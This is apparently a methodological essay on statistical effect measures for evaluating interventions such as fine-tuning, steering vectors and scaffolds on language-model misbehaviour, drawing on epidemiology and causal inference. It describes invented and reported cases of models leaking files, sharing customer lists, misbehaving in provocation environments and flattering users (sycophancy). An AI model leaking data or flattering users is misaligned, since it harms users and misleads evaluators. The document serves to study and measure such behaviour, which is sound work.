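Mindel Sheps argued that the right denominator for an effect is the number of people whom the treatment could have affected. Her two main examples, which Huitfeldt (2023) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps*, are a polio vaccine and smoking. The vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught polio, so its benefit should be measured as a share of those cases. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have survived, so its harm should be measured as a share of those people. She therefore recommended the risk ratio when an intervention reduces risk and the survival ratio when it increases risk.

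Huitfeldt and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make these ratios stable. They suppose that some people carry a switch, an unobserved characteristic that determines whether the treatment works on them. The same model can describe episodes with a language model. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to stop and ask for permission whenever a task involves a password, and that doing so always prevents misbehaviour. If a share q of episodes involve a password, and these episodes are no more or less prone to misbehaviour than others, then fine-tuning removes a share q of the misbehaviour:

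p1 = p0(1 − q).

The risk ratio is 1 − q at every baseline. Now suppose that an intervention always causes misbehaviour in a share g of episodes. An episode then stays clean only if it would have been clean anyway and does not contain the switch, so

1 − p1 = (1 − p0)(1 − g),

and the survival ratio is 1 − g at every baseline.

The next table shows two further possibilities, with invented examples for language models. In these cases the switch works when the intervention is absent, and following Sheps' rule leads to the wrong choice of ratio.

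| What the switch does | Example | Effect on the behaviour | Stable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention always prevents the behaviour | Fine-tuning makes the model ask permission in tasks with passwords | Rarer | Risk ratio |
| The intervention always causes the behaviour | Fine-tuning makes the model leak any file with a certain label | More common | Survival ratio |
| The behaviour always occurs without the intervention | The model shares any customer list unless an instruction forbids it | Rarer | Survival ratio |
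| The behaviour never occurs without the intervention | The model cannot send certain files until developers add an email tool | More common | Risk ratio |

The ratio is stable only if one kind of switch accounts for the whole effect and the intervention never causes the behaviour in some episodes while preventing it in others. The switches also have to be unrelated to the baseline risk and equally common in the test and in deployment. Huitfeldt and colleagues call their assumptions strong, expect real treatments to meet them only approximately, and describe their argument as purely theoretical. They cite evidence from a 2002 study that the risk ratio is fairly stable for treatments that lower risk, but they know of no comparable test of the survival ratio for treatments that raise risk.

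Huitfeldt and colleagues use a vaccine's side effects to show how much the choice of ratio can matter. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. A doctor who applied this risk ratio to a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, and might advise against it. The survival ratio from the same study was 0.999973, which would put the same patient's risk at about 1.0027%. Huitfeldt and colleagues find the lower figure much more realistic, because it is what we would expect if about 27 people in a million were susceptible to this side effect. They concede that susceptibility may be related to baseline risk, in which case the true figure would be higher.

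Their reason for expecting the first two kinds of switch is partly evolutionary. No human ancestor took penicillin, so a gene that causes an allergic reaction to it could spread without doing harm. A gene that prevented every severe allergic reaction in people who don't take penicillin would have been useful enough that everyone would now have it, so it could not explain why patients respond differently.

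This reasoning doesn't carry over to language models. Developers often train models on instructions and tools like those they later add or remove, so a model may well have learned to share customer lists unless told otherwise. Sheps' rule could then give the wrong ratio for an instruction that forbids sharing them. The evolutionary argument also depends on a default state, such as not taking penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that it gives no guidance for a variable such as sex, which has no default. The same problem arises when comparing two mixtures of training data, since neither is the default.

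They also limit the case for the risk ratio to fairly specific outcomes. A drug can be sufficient to prevent rheumatic fever, but no drug is sufficient to prevent death from every cause, so the argument doesn't apply to overall mortality. "Misbehaviour of any kind" is a similarly broad outcome. If fine-tuning prevents leaks but not lies, its risk ratio for misbehaviour overall will depend on the share of misbehaviour that is leaks, which is likely to differ between a test and deployment.

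Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning can't justify assuming a stable odds ratio. Suppose two groups have the same share of episodes with each kind of switch. The combined group then has those shares too, so if equal shares guaranteed equal odds ratios, all three odds ratios would be equal. Because the odds ratio is not collapsible, that can happen only if the two groups have the same baseline and treated rates or if the intervention has no effect. In either case, every other effect measure is also the same in both groups.

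They rightly warn against generalising too far from this result. Equally common switches don't produce a stable odds ratio, but another mechanism could. For example, if an intervention added the same amount to the log-odds of the behaviour in every episode, the odds ratio would be the same for every episode, although it would still change when evaluators pooled episodes with different baselines. The section on steering considers whether steering works this way.

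### The same formula attacked and defended

Sheps' rule leads to the switch relative risk, which divides p1 − p0 by 1 − p0 for an increase and by p0 for a reduction. The first formula is Cheng's causal power, in the form that Comolatti and Hoel also give, so it ranks increases in the same order as Good's measure. The second is her preventive power with a minus sign. The switch model also shares Cheng's assumption that a cause works independently of the background causes. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (2013) explains that if two observed causes tend to occur together, Cheng calculates the power of one from cases in which the other is absent. A developer who usually combines fine-tuning with an output filter could likewise test fine-tuning with the filter off.

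Cheng therefore reached the formula in much the same way as Huitfeldt and colleagues, and others had found parts of it much earlier. According to Huitfeldt, the entomologist W. S. Abbott published the version for increases, in 1925, to measure how well insect sprays work, since some insects die without being sprayed. In 1939 another entomologist, C. I. Bliss, extended it to reductions. Huitfeldt takes these repeated discoveries as a sign that the idea is natural. They are only weak evidence that effects on language models follow the formula, because insecticides and medicines may share a mechanism that steering and fine-tuning lack.

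Sprenger also derived this measure, from symmetry and a restricted No Dilution condition, but rejected it because he thought an irrelevant event should be able to dilute an effect. Huitfeldt and colleagues defend the same formula because its value can stay the same when the baseline changes. For reductions, the property Sprenger objected to is mathematically the same as the one Huitfeldt and colleagues value. The random audit mark in the earlier example turned a fall from 10% to 4% into a fall from 5% to 2%. Moving to a deployment with half as many opportunities to misbehave has the same effect. Both changes multiply the two rates by 0.5, so a measure that depends only on those rates must have the same value in both cases.

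The disagreement is therefore about what the measure is for. A measure of how many incidents an intervention prevents in a given setting should fall when there are fewer incidents to prevent, but predicting the treated rate in another setting requires a measure that stays the same across settings. Sprenger's objection applies to using the switch relative risk to measure prevented incidents, but not to using it to predict treated rates.

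When a behaviour is rare, the switch relative risk has the practical drawback of giving an increase a much smaller magnitude than the decrease it reverses. If an intervention halves misbehaviour from 2% to 1%, the switch relative risk is −0.5. If a developer later removes the intervention and the rate returns to 2%, it is only +0.01. By contrast, reversing an intervention changes only the sign of the risk difference and the log odds ratio. Someone who uses the switch relative risk to compare helpful and harmful interventions could therefore conclude that a harm is trivial even when it exactly cancels the benefit.

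### Behaviours that never appear in the tests

Järviniemi and colleagues often saw no misbehaviour even after modifying their environments. GPT-5, for example, never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments, with 317 to 793 episodes in each. When the observed baseline rate is zero, the risk ratio and the odds ratio are both undefined.

Such results still allow a true rate above zero. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of 300 independent episodes, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so 0 cases in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. If a model shows 0 cases in 300 both with and without an intervention, the intervention is unlikely to have changed the rate by much more than one percentage point in either direction. But we can't usefully estimate the ratio, since the intervention might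 have removed the behaviour entirely or made it ten times as common.

A few observed cases are not enough to estimate a risk ratio reliably. Suppose the original model misbehaves in 3 of 300 episodes and the fine-tuned model in none of 300. The estimated risk ratio is 0, which implies that fine-tuning eliminated the misbehavior. But even if fine-tuning had no effect, there would be a one in eight chance that all three cases came from the original model, since each was equally likely to come from either.

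Some statisticians add a small number to each count to avoid dividing by zero, but the result depends heavily on the number they choose. In this example, adding 0.5 to every cell gives a risk ratio of 0.14, and adding 1 gives 0.25. Järviniemi and colleagues instead used Bayesian regression, which combines the data with a prior distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Their prior made it unlikely that one setting of a factor would change the odds more than about sevenfold. This method always yields an estimate, but with very few cases the estimate mostly reflects the prior, so they left six of the 23 models out of their comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors.

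More episodes would solve the problem, but the number required grows quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. A team needs about 200 episodes with each model to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, and about 4,700 to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, according to the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. This is a good reason to test in environments that provoke misbehaviour, but the team then has to work out what the result implies where the baseline rate is much lower.

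When a team uses a test result to predict the rate of misbehaviour in deployment, the choice between the risk ratio and the odds ratio matters more if the test baseline is high. With a deployment baseline of 0.1%, a fall from 20% to 10% in testing implies a deployment rate of 0.050% if the risk ratio is stable, or 0.044% if the odds ratio is. A fall from 90% to 80% has the same odds ratio, so it also implies 0.044% if that ratio is stable, but 0.089% if the risk ratio is. The team can reduce this uncertainty by provoking misbehaviour no more than it needs to measure the effect with the number of test episodes it can run.

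Testing an intervention at a second baseline can show which measure is stable. Suppose an intervention lowers misbehaviour from 20% to 10% in one environment. In another environment with a baseline of 60%, it should lower misbehaviour to 50% if the difference is stable, 40% if the odds ratio is stable, and 30% if the risk ratio is stable. A few hundred episodes are enough to distinguish these predictions. A result near 40% would still not establish the effect at a baseline of 0.1%, because the rare episodes in which a model misbehaves without provocation may differ in kind from those that evaluators construct. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their own results generalise to more natural settings.

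## What an average effect hides

Suppose a steering vector changes which users a model flatters. The model flatters exactly those users who state an opinion when the vector is off, and exactly those who don't when it is on. Half of the prompts contain an opinion, and a coin toss decides whether the vector is on.

| Prompts | Flattery, vector off | Flattery, vector on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
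| User states an opinion | 100% | 0% | −100 points |
| User states no opinion | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Switching the vector reverses the model's behaviour on every prompt, yet the overall difference is zero, and the risk ratio, survival ratio and odds ratio are all 1.

A developer who looked only at the averages would discard the vector, even though applying it only to prompts that contain an opinion would eliminate the flattery. The average effect of zero also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of them contained an opinion, the same vector would lower the rate of flattery from 80% to 20%.

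*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) reviews the terms for such cases. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all cases, a conditional effect is the same mean within a subgroup, and an individual effect is the difference for a single case. One of the paper's examples is the instruction "Answer in a politically neutral tone", which changes a language model's output a great deal when the rest of the prompt concerns politics and hardly at all otherwise. Averaging over all prompts makes this effect look smaller, whereas in the flattery example the conditional effects cancel because they have opposite signs.

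### The strength of an arrow in bits

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, reject the average causal effect as a measure of how strong an arrow in a causal graph is, and they do so because of an example with this structure. They start from five postulates:

- An arrow can have zero strength only if the graph without it still satisfies the causal Markov condition. (This condition requires that, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its own effects tells us more about it.)
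- If the graph is just X → Y, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between X and Y, which is the average number of bits that knowing one provides about the other.
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength is at least the information that X provides about Y when we already know Y's other direct causes.
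- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

The average effect violates the first postulate. It gives the arrow from the vector to flattery a strength of zero, so we should be able to delete the arrow. But the graph without the arrow implies that flattery doesn't depend on the vector's setting once we know whether the user stated an opinion, when in fact the setting then fully determines flattery.

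Their own measure treats an arrow as a wire. Cutting the wire from X to Y leaves an open end at Y, and they feed this end with an independent copy of X, a random value that has the same distribution as X but no connection to it. If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, the probability of Y after the cut is

P_cut(y | z) = Σ P(x′) P(y | x′, z), summed over the values x′ of X.

The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution P and the joint distribution P_cut after the cut:

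Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(x, y, z) / P_cut(x, y, z)].

In the flattery example, the vector and the opinion have four equally likely combinations, and each one determines whether the model flatters. The original distribution gives these four outcomes a probability of 1/4 each. After the cut, flattery depends on a separate coin toss instead of the vector's actual setting, so there are eight outcomes with a probability of 1/8 each. Each of the four original outcomes is twice as likely before the cut as after it, so the log ratio is log₂(2) = 1 for each, and the strength is 1 bit.

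Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. The arrow's strength is how much this changes the pattern of infections. Researchers can simulate the cut using recorded data and a fitted model of how Y depends on its causes. They shuffle the values of X among the cases and recompute Y.

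### Limits of the measure

Relative entropy is never negative, so this measure doesn't show whether an intervention helped or harmed. Suppose an intervention is on in half of all episodes, and the graph contains only the intervention and the behaviour. A fall in misbehaviour from 10% to 4% has a strength of about 0.01 bits, and so does a rise from 4% to 10%. A developer would need the two rates to know which had happened.

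*Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) criticises information measures for depending on how often the cause occurs. Winning the lottery has a large effect on what a person spends. But hardly anyone wins, so knowing whether a random person has won provides almost no information about spending, and the strength of the arrow is close to zero. Similarly, if the steering vector were on in only 1% of episodes, the arrow's strength would fall from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, although the vector would still reverse the model's behaviour whenever it was on. Suppes' measure also depends on how often researchers apply a treatment.

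They also object that the strength of a set of arrows doesn't answer a clear causal question. In the earlier birth-control example, the pill's direct and indirect effects on thrombosis cancelled exactly. Someone who asks how much the pill changes her total risk should get the answer zero. But the last postulate doesn't allow a set of arrows to have zero strength when one of them has an effect.

Schamberg and colleagues therefore propose measuring the effect of setting the cause, X, to one particular value. They compare the distribution of Y under that intervention with its distribution when X varies as usual. In one of their examples, a cause is present in a seventh of cases and raises the rate of an outcome from 10% to 80%, which makes the overall rate 20%. Setting the cause to "present" has an effect of 1.2 bits. Setting it to "absent" has an effect of only 0.05 bits, because the cause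 is usually absent anyway. This measures how far an intervention departs from the normal course of events, but it still has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the intervention makes the outcome more or less likely.

The arrow measure can miss redundant causes, much as the difference measure missed the effect of the poison because of the second assassin. Suppose a sender transmits a fair random bit along three wires and the receiver takes the majority value. Cutting any one wire doesn't change the result, so each arrow has zero strength, although the three together have a strength of 1 bit.

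For evaluators, the most serious limit is that the measure can reveal a reversal only if the graph includes the factor the reversal depends on. If nobody recorded which users stated opinions, the graph contains only the vector and flattery, and the second postulate makes the strength of the arrow between them equal to their mutual information, which is zero. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they expect the right choice of measure to depend on its purpose. Their measure is useful for deciding which arrows a causal graph needs, because the sign of an effect doesn't matter for that decision.

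### How many cases were prevented and how many caused

When the second factor is unknown, equal rates of 50% could mean that the vector reversed every response or that it changed none. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) points out that a causal graph and the joint distribution of its variables do not determine what would have happened in a particular case. The two rates do, however, limit the possibilities.

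Write Y = 1 for misbehaviour and Y = 0 for a clean episode, so that Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes without and with the intervention. For an intervention that is meant to produce clean episodes, the three probabilities of causation introduced earlier become:

- Necessity: P(Y(0) = 1 | intervention on, clean), the chance that a clean episode would otherwise have gone wrong.
- Sufficiency: P(Y(1) = 0 | intervention off, misbehaviour), the chance that the intervention would have prevented a given case of misbehaviour.
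- Necessity and sufficiency: P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0), the share of all episodes in which the intervention prevents misbehaviour.

Suppose that misbehaviour falls from 20% to 10% in a randomized test. Let a be the share of episodes in which the intervention prevents misbehaviour, b the share in which it causes misbehaviour, and c the share in which misbehaviour occurs either way. Then

a + c = 20%

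b + c = 10%.

Since b can't be negative, c lies between 0% and 10%, so a lies between 10% and 20% and b between 0% and 10%. The table shows the two extremes.

| | Fewest new cases | Most new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented (a) | 10% | 20% |
| Newly caused (b) | 0% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour either way (c) | 10% | 0% |
| Clean either way | 80% | 70% |
| Probability of sufficiency | 50% | 100% |
| Probability of necessity | 11% | 22% |

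In the first extreme, the intervention removes half of the misbehaviour and introduces none. In the second, it removes all of the original misbehaviour but introduces new misbehaviour in previously clean episodes. The average effect is −10 points in both.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved general bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation*. Given only the two experimental rates, the share of prevented cases is at least p0 − p1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1. In the flattery example, the bounds are 0% and 50%, and the true share is at the upper end. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that these bounds need no assumptions about the causal structure, and that knowing even part of the structure can tighten them.

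If the intervention doesn't have the opposite effect in any episode, the share of prevented cases equals the difference, here 10%. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) calls this assumption monotonicity and warns that it may not hold in practice. An evaluator who wants to know whether an intervention backfires on some prompts can't assume monotonicity, because that would mean assuming it never backfires.

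It is better to collect more information about each episode. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds by using covariates, which are features measured for each case. Suppose half the test prompts are risky and half are ordinary. Misbehaviour falls from 40% to 5% on risky prompts and rises from 0% to 15% on ordinary ones, so the overall rate falls from 20% to 10%. Ordinary prompts had no misbehaviour to prevent, so the intervention must have caused new misbehaviour on 15% of them. On risky prompts, it prevented misbehaviour in 35% to 40% of cases and caused it in at most 5%. Across the whole test, it prevented misbehaviour on 17.5% to 20% of prompts and caused it on 7.5% to 10%. From the overall rates alone, the evaluator could not have ruled out that the intervention caused no new misbehaviour.

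Logs of what customers choose can also help. Suppose the intervention is a safety setting, and the randomized test again finds misbehaviour in 20% of episodes with the setting off and 10% with it on. In ordinary use, 6% of episodes have the setting on and are clean, and 12% have it off and contain misbehaviour. Only episodes in these two groups can be ones where the setting prevents misbehaviour, because the others either contain misbehaviour with the setting on or are clean with it off. The setting can therefore prevent misbehaviour in at most 18% of episodes, whereas the test alone gives a limit of 20%. *Causality in the Can* (2024) gives the full bounds for combining experiments with observations. Logs alone are much less useful. In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), the lower bound from purely observational data is zero.

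The split between prevented and newly caused cases matters if the new cases are more serious than the prevented ones or affect different people, even though it does not change the total number of incidents. It also matters if the developer can apply the intervention selectively, as with the steering vector and the users who state opinions.

### Running the same prompt both ways

Medical researchers have to rely on such bounds, but a developer can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. If decoding is deterministic, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, each run has one possible result. The developer then observes both Y(0) and Y(1) for every prompt and can count the prevented and newly caused cases.

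These counts describe particular wordings. Yang and colleagues found that a paraphrase alone can change a model's answer, so an intervention that backfires on one prompt may not backfire on a rephrased version. Results may also vary between identical runs. Running the unmodified model twice and comparing the results for each prompt gives an estimate of this noise.

Deployed models often sample words in proportion to their probabilities, in which case the individual effect depends on how we pair the random draws. Suppose that on one prompt a model misbehaves with probability 20%, or 10% when steered. We can simulate the unsteered model by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and counting it as misbehaviour if u is below 0.2. For the steered model, we could reuse u and count misbehaviour if it is below 0.1, draw a new number, or reuse u but count misbehaviour if it is above 0.9.

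| Random numbers in the steered run | Prevented | Newly caused |
|---|---|---|
| Same number, low values give misbehaviour | 10% | 0% |
| New, independent number | 18% | 8% |
| Same number, high values give misbehaviour | 20% | 10% |

All three methods reproduce the 20% and 10% rates exactly, so no test of the model's outputs could show that any one of them is right. The claim that steering would have prevented the misbehaviour in a particular sampled response is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a pairing.

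Researchers usually choose one based on the Gumbel-max trick. A language model gives each possible next word a score. Adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the word with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the method to student writing, cites the advantage that a program can record the random numbers, change the model's input, and replay the same numbers with the new scores. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared random numbers to compare different models, such as two Llama models of different sizes.

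*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) justifies this pairing by a property called counterfactual stability. The replay can switch from the original word to another only if the change made the other word more probable relative to the original. When there are only two possible responses, the method gives the first row of the table, with no newly caused cases. That is a sensible convention, but the zero follows from the pairing, so the developer should not report it as a discovery about the model. In longer texts, once one word differs, the shared numbers apply to different sentences.

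Shared random numbers are still useful for seeing what an intervention changes in a text, since two independent samples would differ even without the intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) used shared random numbers to generate pairs of texts with and without common interventions on a model's internals, and found that the interventions had considerable unwanted side effects.

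A safer way to measure how often an intervention backfires is to sample each prompt many times with and without it and compare the two rates for each prompt. These rates do not depend on how individual responses are paired, but estimating them takes many samples. If steering has no effect on a prompt with a 50% rate, and an evaluator draws ten responses with steering and ten without, there is about an even chance that the two observed rates will differ by at least 20 points. An evaluator who overlooks this sampling noise will find many prompts that steering seems to make worse. Steering does move some prompts in the wrong direction, as the next section describes. With fine-tuning, a prompt-by-prompt comparison describes one training run, and a second run may affect different prompts.

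### Opposite effects on the same questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides a large example of effects that cancel. A scaffold is a program around a language model that controls which prompts the model receives and what happens to its answers. Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six models on four safety benchmarks, for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether the model refuses the right requests. Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras set the randomness of the models' word choices to zero where the provider allowed it. The analysis covers 60,112 scored responses.

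Two of the scaffolds lowered the overall share of safe responses by only 0.8 percentage points. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other added a second copy of the model as a critic. The third, map-reduce, had the model split a question into sub-questions, answer each one separately, and combine the results. It lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

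The pooled loss is a poor guide to the effect on any particular model or benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly. Truthfulness fell by 19.3 points, but the benchmark on refusals improved by 8.4. The pooled loss averages these results, weighted by the number of responses, so a different mix of models and benchmarks would have given a different number.

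In the sycophancy benchmark, a model gives its opinion after the user has revealed their own, and it passes if it doesn't choose the answer that suits the user. The next table shows the pass rates of the five models with valid data.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
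| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 points |

The pooled change is close to zero and not statistically significant, but the differences between models are far too large to be chance. The scaffold made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less so, but somebody who read only the last row would conclude that it had no effect. Four of the five models started anywhere from 11% to 49% and ended between about 30% and 33%. The scaffold may affect the final answer more than the model's own tendency does, but the study did not test this.

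Averages for single models also hide changes that cancel out. From the pooled rates alone, the share of answers that changed in either direction could be anything from 0.4% to 68%. Gringras could count the changes because the models answered the same questions under both conditions. Of 2,473 pairs of answers, 336 went from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 went the other way, so 27% changed, for a net gain of six non-sycophantic answers. The models' net changes in the table account for only about 220 of these 666 changes, so about two-thirds cancelled out within individual models.

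Some of these changes may be noise, especially for GPT-5.2, where users can't set the randomness to zero. The pattern also appeared outside safety. On a control set of factual questions about AI, 30.9% of answers switched between right and wrong under map-reduce, while the pooled score fell by 0.8 points.

The benchmarks' format also accounts for part of the pooled loss of 7.3 points. Three of the four use multiple-choice questions, and the map-reduce scaffold rarely passed the answer options on to the calls that handled the sub-questions. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The scaffold may therefore have reduced the models' test scores more than their safety.

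In an exploratory analysis, Gringras looked for a feature that might explain why sycophancy moved in both directions. Map-reduce raised sycophancy by 6.2 points in pairs where the sub-questions repeated details such as the user's political leaning, and lowered it by 4.3 points in the other pairs. Unlike whether a user states an opinion, which is settled before anyone switches on the steering vector, this feature arose during the intervention, because the model wrote the sub-questions as part of the map-reduce run. The questions that prompted it to repeat such details may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the details caused the sycophancy. A researcher could test this by deleting the details from the sub-questions and running the same items again.

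## Measuring the effect of steering

A developer sets the strength of steering with λ, the number that multiplies the steering vector, and each value of λ gives a different treated rate. The effect of steering is therefore a curve over values of λ, which researchers call a dose-response curve, as in drug trials. p1 is one point on this curve. To compare two steering vectors, an evaluator usually has to reduce each curve to a single number.

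Which steering vector ranks best can depend on the effect measure. In this invented example, two vectors reduce misbehaviour in the same model but also lower its accuracy on maths problems.

| Dose | Misbehaviour, vector A | Accuracy lost, vector A | Misbehaviour, vector B | Accuracy lost, vector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 points | 20% | 0 points |
| 1 | 14% | 0 points | 17% | 1 point |
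| 2 | 11% | 1 point | 12% | 3 points |
| 3 | 12% | 2 points | 7% | 6 points |

Vector A has the steeper slope near zero, while B does better at a fixed dose of 3. A is better for a developer who will give up at most two points of accuracy, because within that limit it gets down to 11% and B only gets down to 17%. With a limit of six points, B is better. Both vectors start from the same baseline, so the rankings differ only because we summarise the curves in different ways.

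### Three ways to summarise a curve

Comparing vectors at a fixed dose is fair only if one unit of dose means the same thing for each. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors against sycophancy in two models. In Gemma, vectors for critical personas stood out most from random vectors at a coefficient of 2,000, while in Qwen some vectors were already degrading the text at 500. Researchers therefore often rescale the dose. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) steers individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and measures the dose in standard deviations of each head's activations along the steering direction. *Steering the Language Axis* instead uses multiples of the average distance between a model's activations for two languages.

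Reporting a slope avoids having to choose one dose, although the slope still depends on the unit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the results at seven doses between −1.5 and 1.5 and uses its slope as the vector's "steerability". But a slope doesn't show where the effect levels off. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which compares steering curves between deployment contexts, applies the pharmacological distinction between potency, which is high when a drug works at a low dose, and efficacy, which is the drug's maximum effect. Suppose steering a chatbot initially removes four points of misbehaviour per unit and levels off at 20 points, but initially removes only two points per unit when the same model works as an agent. If the vector has lost only potency, doubling the dose restores the full 20 points. If it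 has lost efficacy, the effect may level off at 10 points however high the dose.

The slope at zero steering strength is an especially misleading measure of how much steering degrades a model. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, and proves that steering has no first-order effect on the model's cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts that data. Training has already minimised the cross-entropy, so a small step in any direction barely raises it, and the increase then grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. Judged by the slope at zero, every vector would appear harmless, so developers need to measure the degradation at the strength they intend to use.

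That is an argument for the third summary, the best effect within a limit on lost capability, but somebody has to choose the limit. A common alternative combines the benefit and the lost capability in one score. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the target concept, addresses the user's instruction, and is fluent. They take the harmonic mean of the three ratings as the response's score and pick the dose with the highest average score. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give zero, so a response rated 0 for fluency scores zero however well it expresses the concept. They picked the dose on the same prompts they used to score it, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. A developer can avoid this by choosing the dose on one set of prompts and reporting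 the effect on another.

### Steering on the log-odds scale

Steering has a closer connection with log-odds than other interventions do. A language model converts its scores for the possible next words, called logits, to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If only two answers are possible, the log-odds of one answer is exactly the difference between their logits. And if the logits depend linearly on the steered activation, then

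log-odds at dose λ = log-odds at dose 0 + aλ.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this equation from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The constant a depends on the vector but not on the prompt. Steering would then shift the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, which would keep the odds ratio stable.

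The next table shows what a fall of 1 in log-odds does at three baselines.

| Baseline | Steered rate | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 points | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 1.9% | −3.1 points | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 97.3% | −1.7 points | 0.98 | 0.37 |

Measured by the difference, the effect of steering was about 14 times as large at the first baseline as at the third, although steering pushed the model equally hard at both. A researcher studying the vector will want to know how hard it pushes, while a developer whose model still misbehaves 97.3% of the time will care more about the rate.

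An evaluator who reports log-odds should also say whether they averaged across prompts before or after taking the logarithm. In the earlier example of risky and ordinary prompts, the log-odds fell by 1.39 on every prompt, but the log-odds of the pooled rate fell by only 0.95.

The equation is less accurate when more than two words are possible. Suppose two words, X and Y, express the target concept, and each unit of steering adds 1 to the logit of X, 2 to the logit of Y and nothing to the other logits.

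| Dose | Word X | Word Y | Other words | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 6.0% | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 34.0% | 25.1% | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 58.2% | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 82.4% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The probability of X rises and then falls as Y takes over, so someone who tracked only X would conclude that strong steering backfires. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the probability of nearly every word rises and falls this way. Words outside the target concept peak at lower doses than words within it. The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, as in the last column, where each unit of steering adds between 1.1 and 1.8 to the log-odds. Their model assumes that each word belongs to one concept and that each prompt contains only one concept. Real text does not satisfy these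 assumptions, but they also confirmed the main predictions on eleven language models. The dose at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so no single dose is best for all prompts.

### Causal gain in 23 models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, use the slope of the log-odds at zero intervention as their main measure of causal strength, which they call causal gain. They estimate it from the behaviour's probability p slightly above and below the point of no intervention:

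gain = [logit p(α₀ + h) − logit p(α₀ − h)] / 2h,

where logit p is the log-odds, α is the strength of the intervention, α₀ is its value when nothing is changed, and h is the step. They chose a local slope because several of their dose-response curves flattened or slightly reversed at high strengths.

In tests of 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, steering increased repetitive text in every model. Across these models, the gain averaged 0.19 for repetition (range 0.08 to 0.60) and 0.12 for sycophancy (range 0.01 to 0.47). A gain of 0.19 means that one unit of steering multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 1.2, which would raise its probability from 50% to 54.7%.

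Ten of the models have both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version had the higher gain for repetition in seven of the ten pairs, but for sycophancy in only two. Each model has its own steering vector, so these comparisons don't separate a change in the model's sensitivity from a change in the vector.

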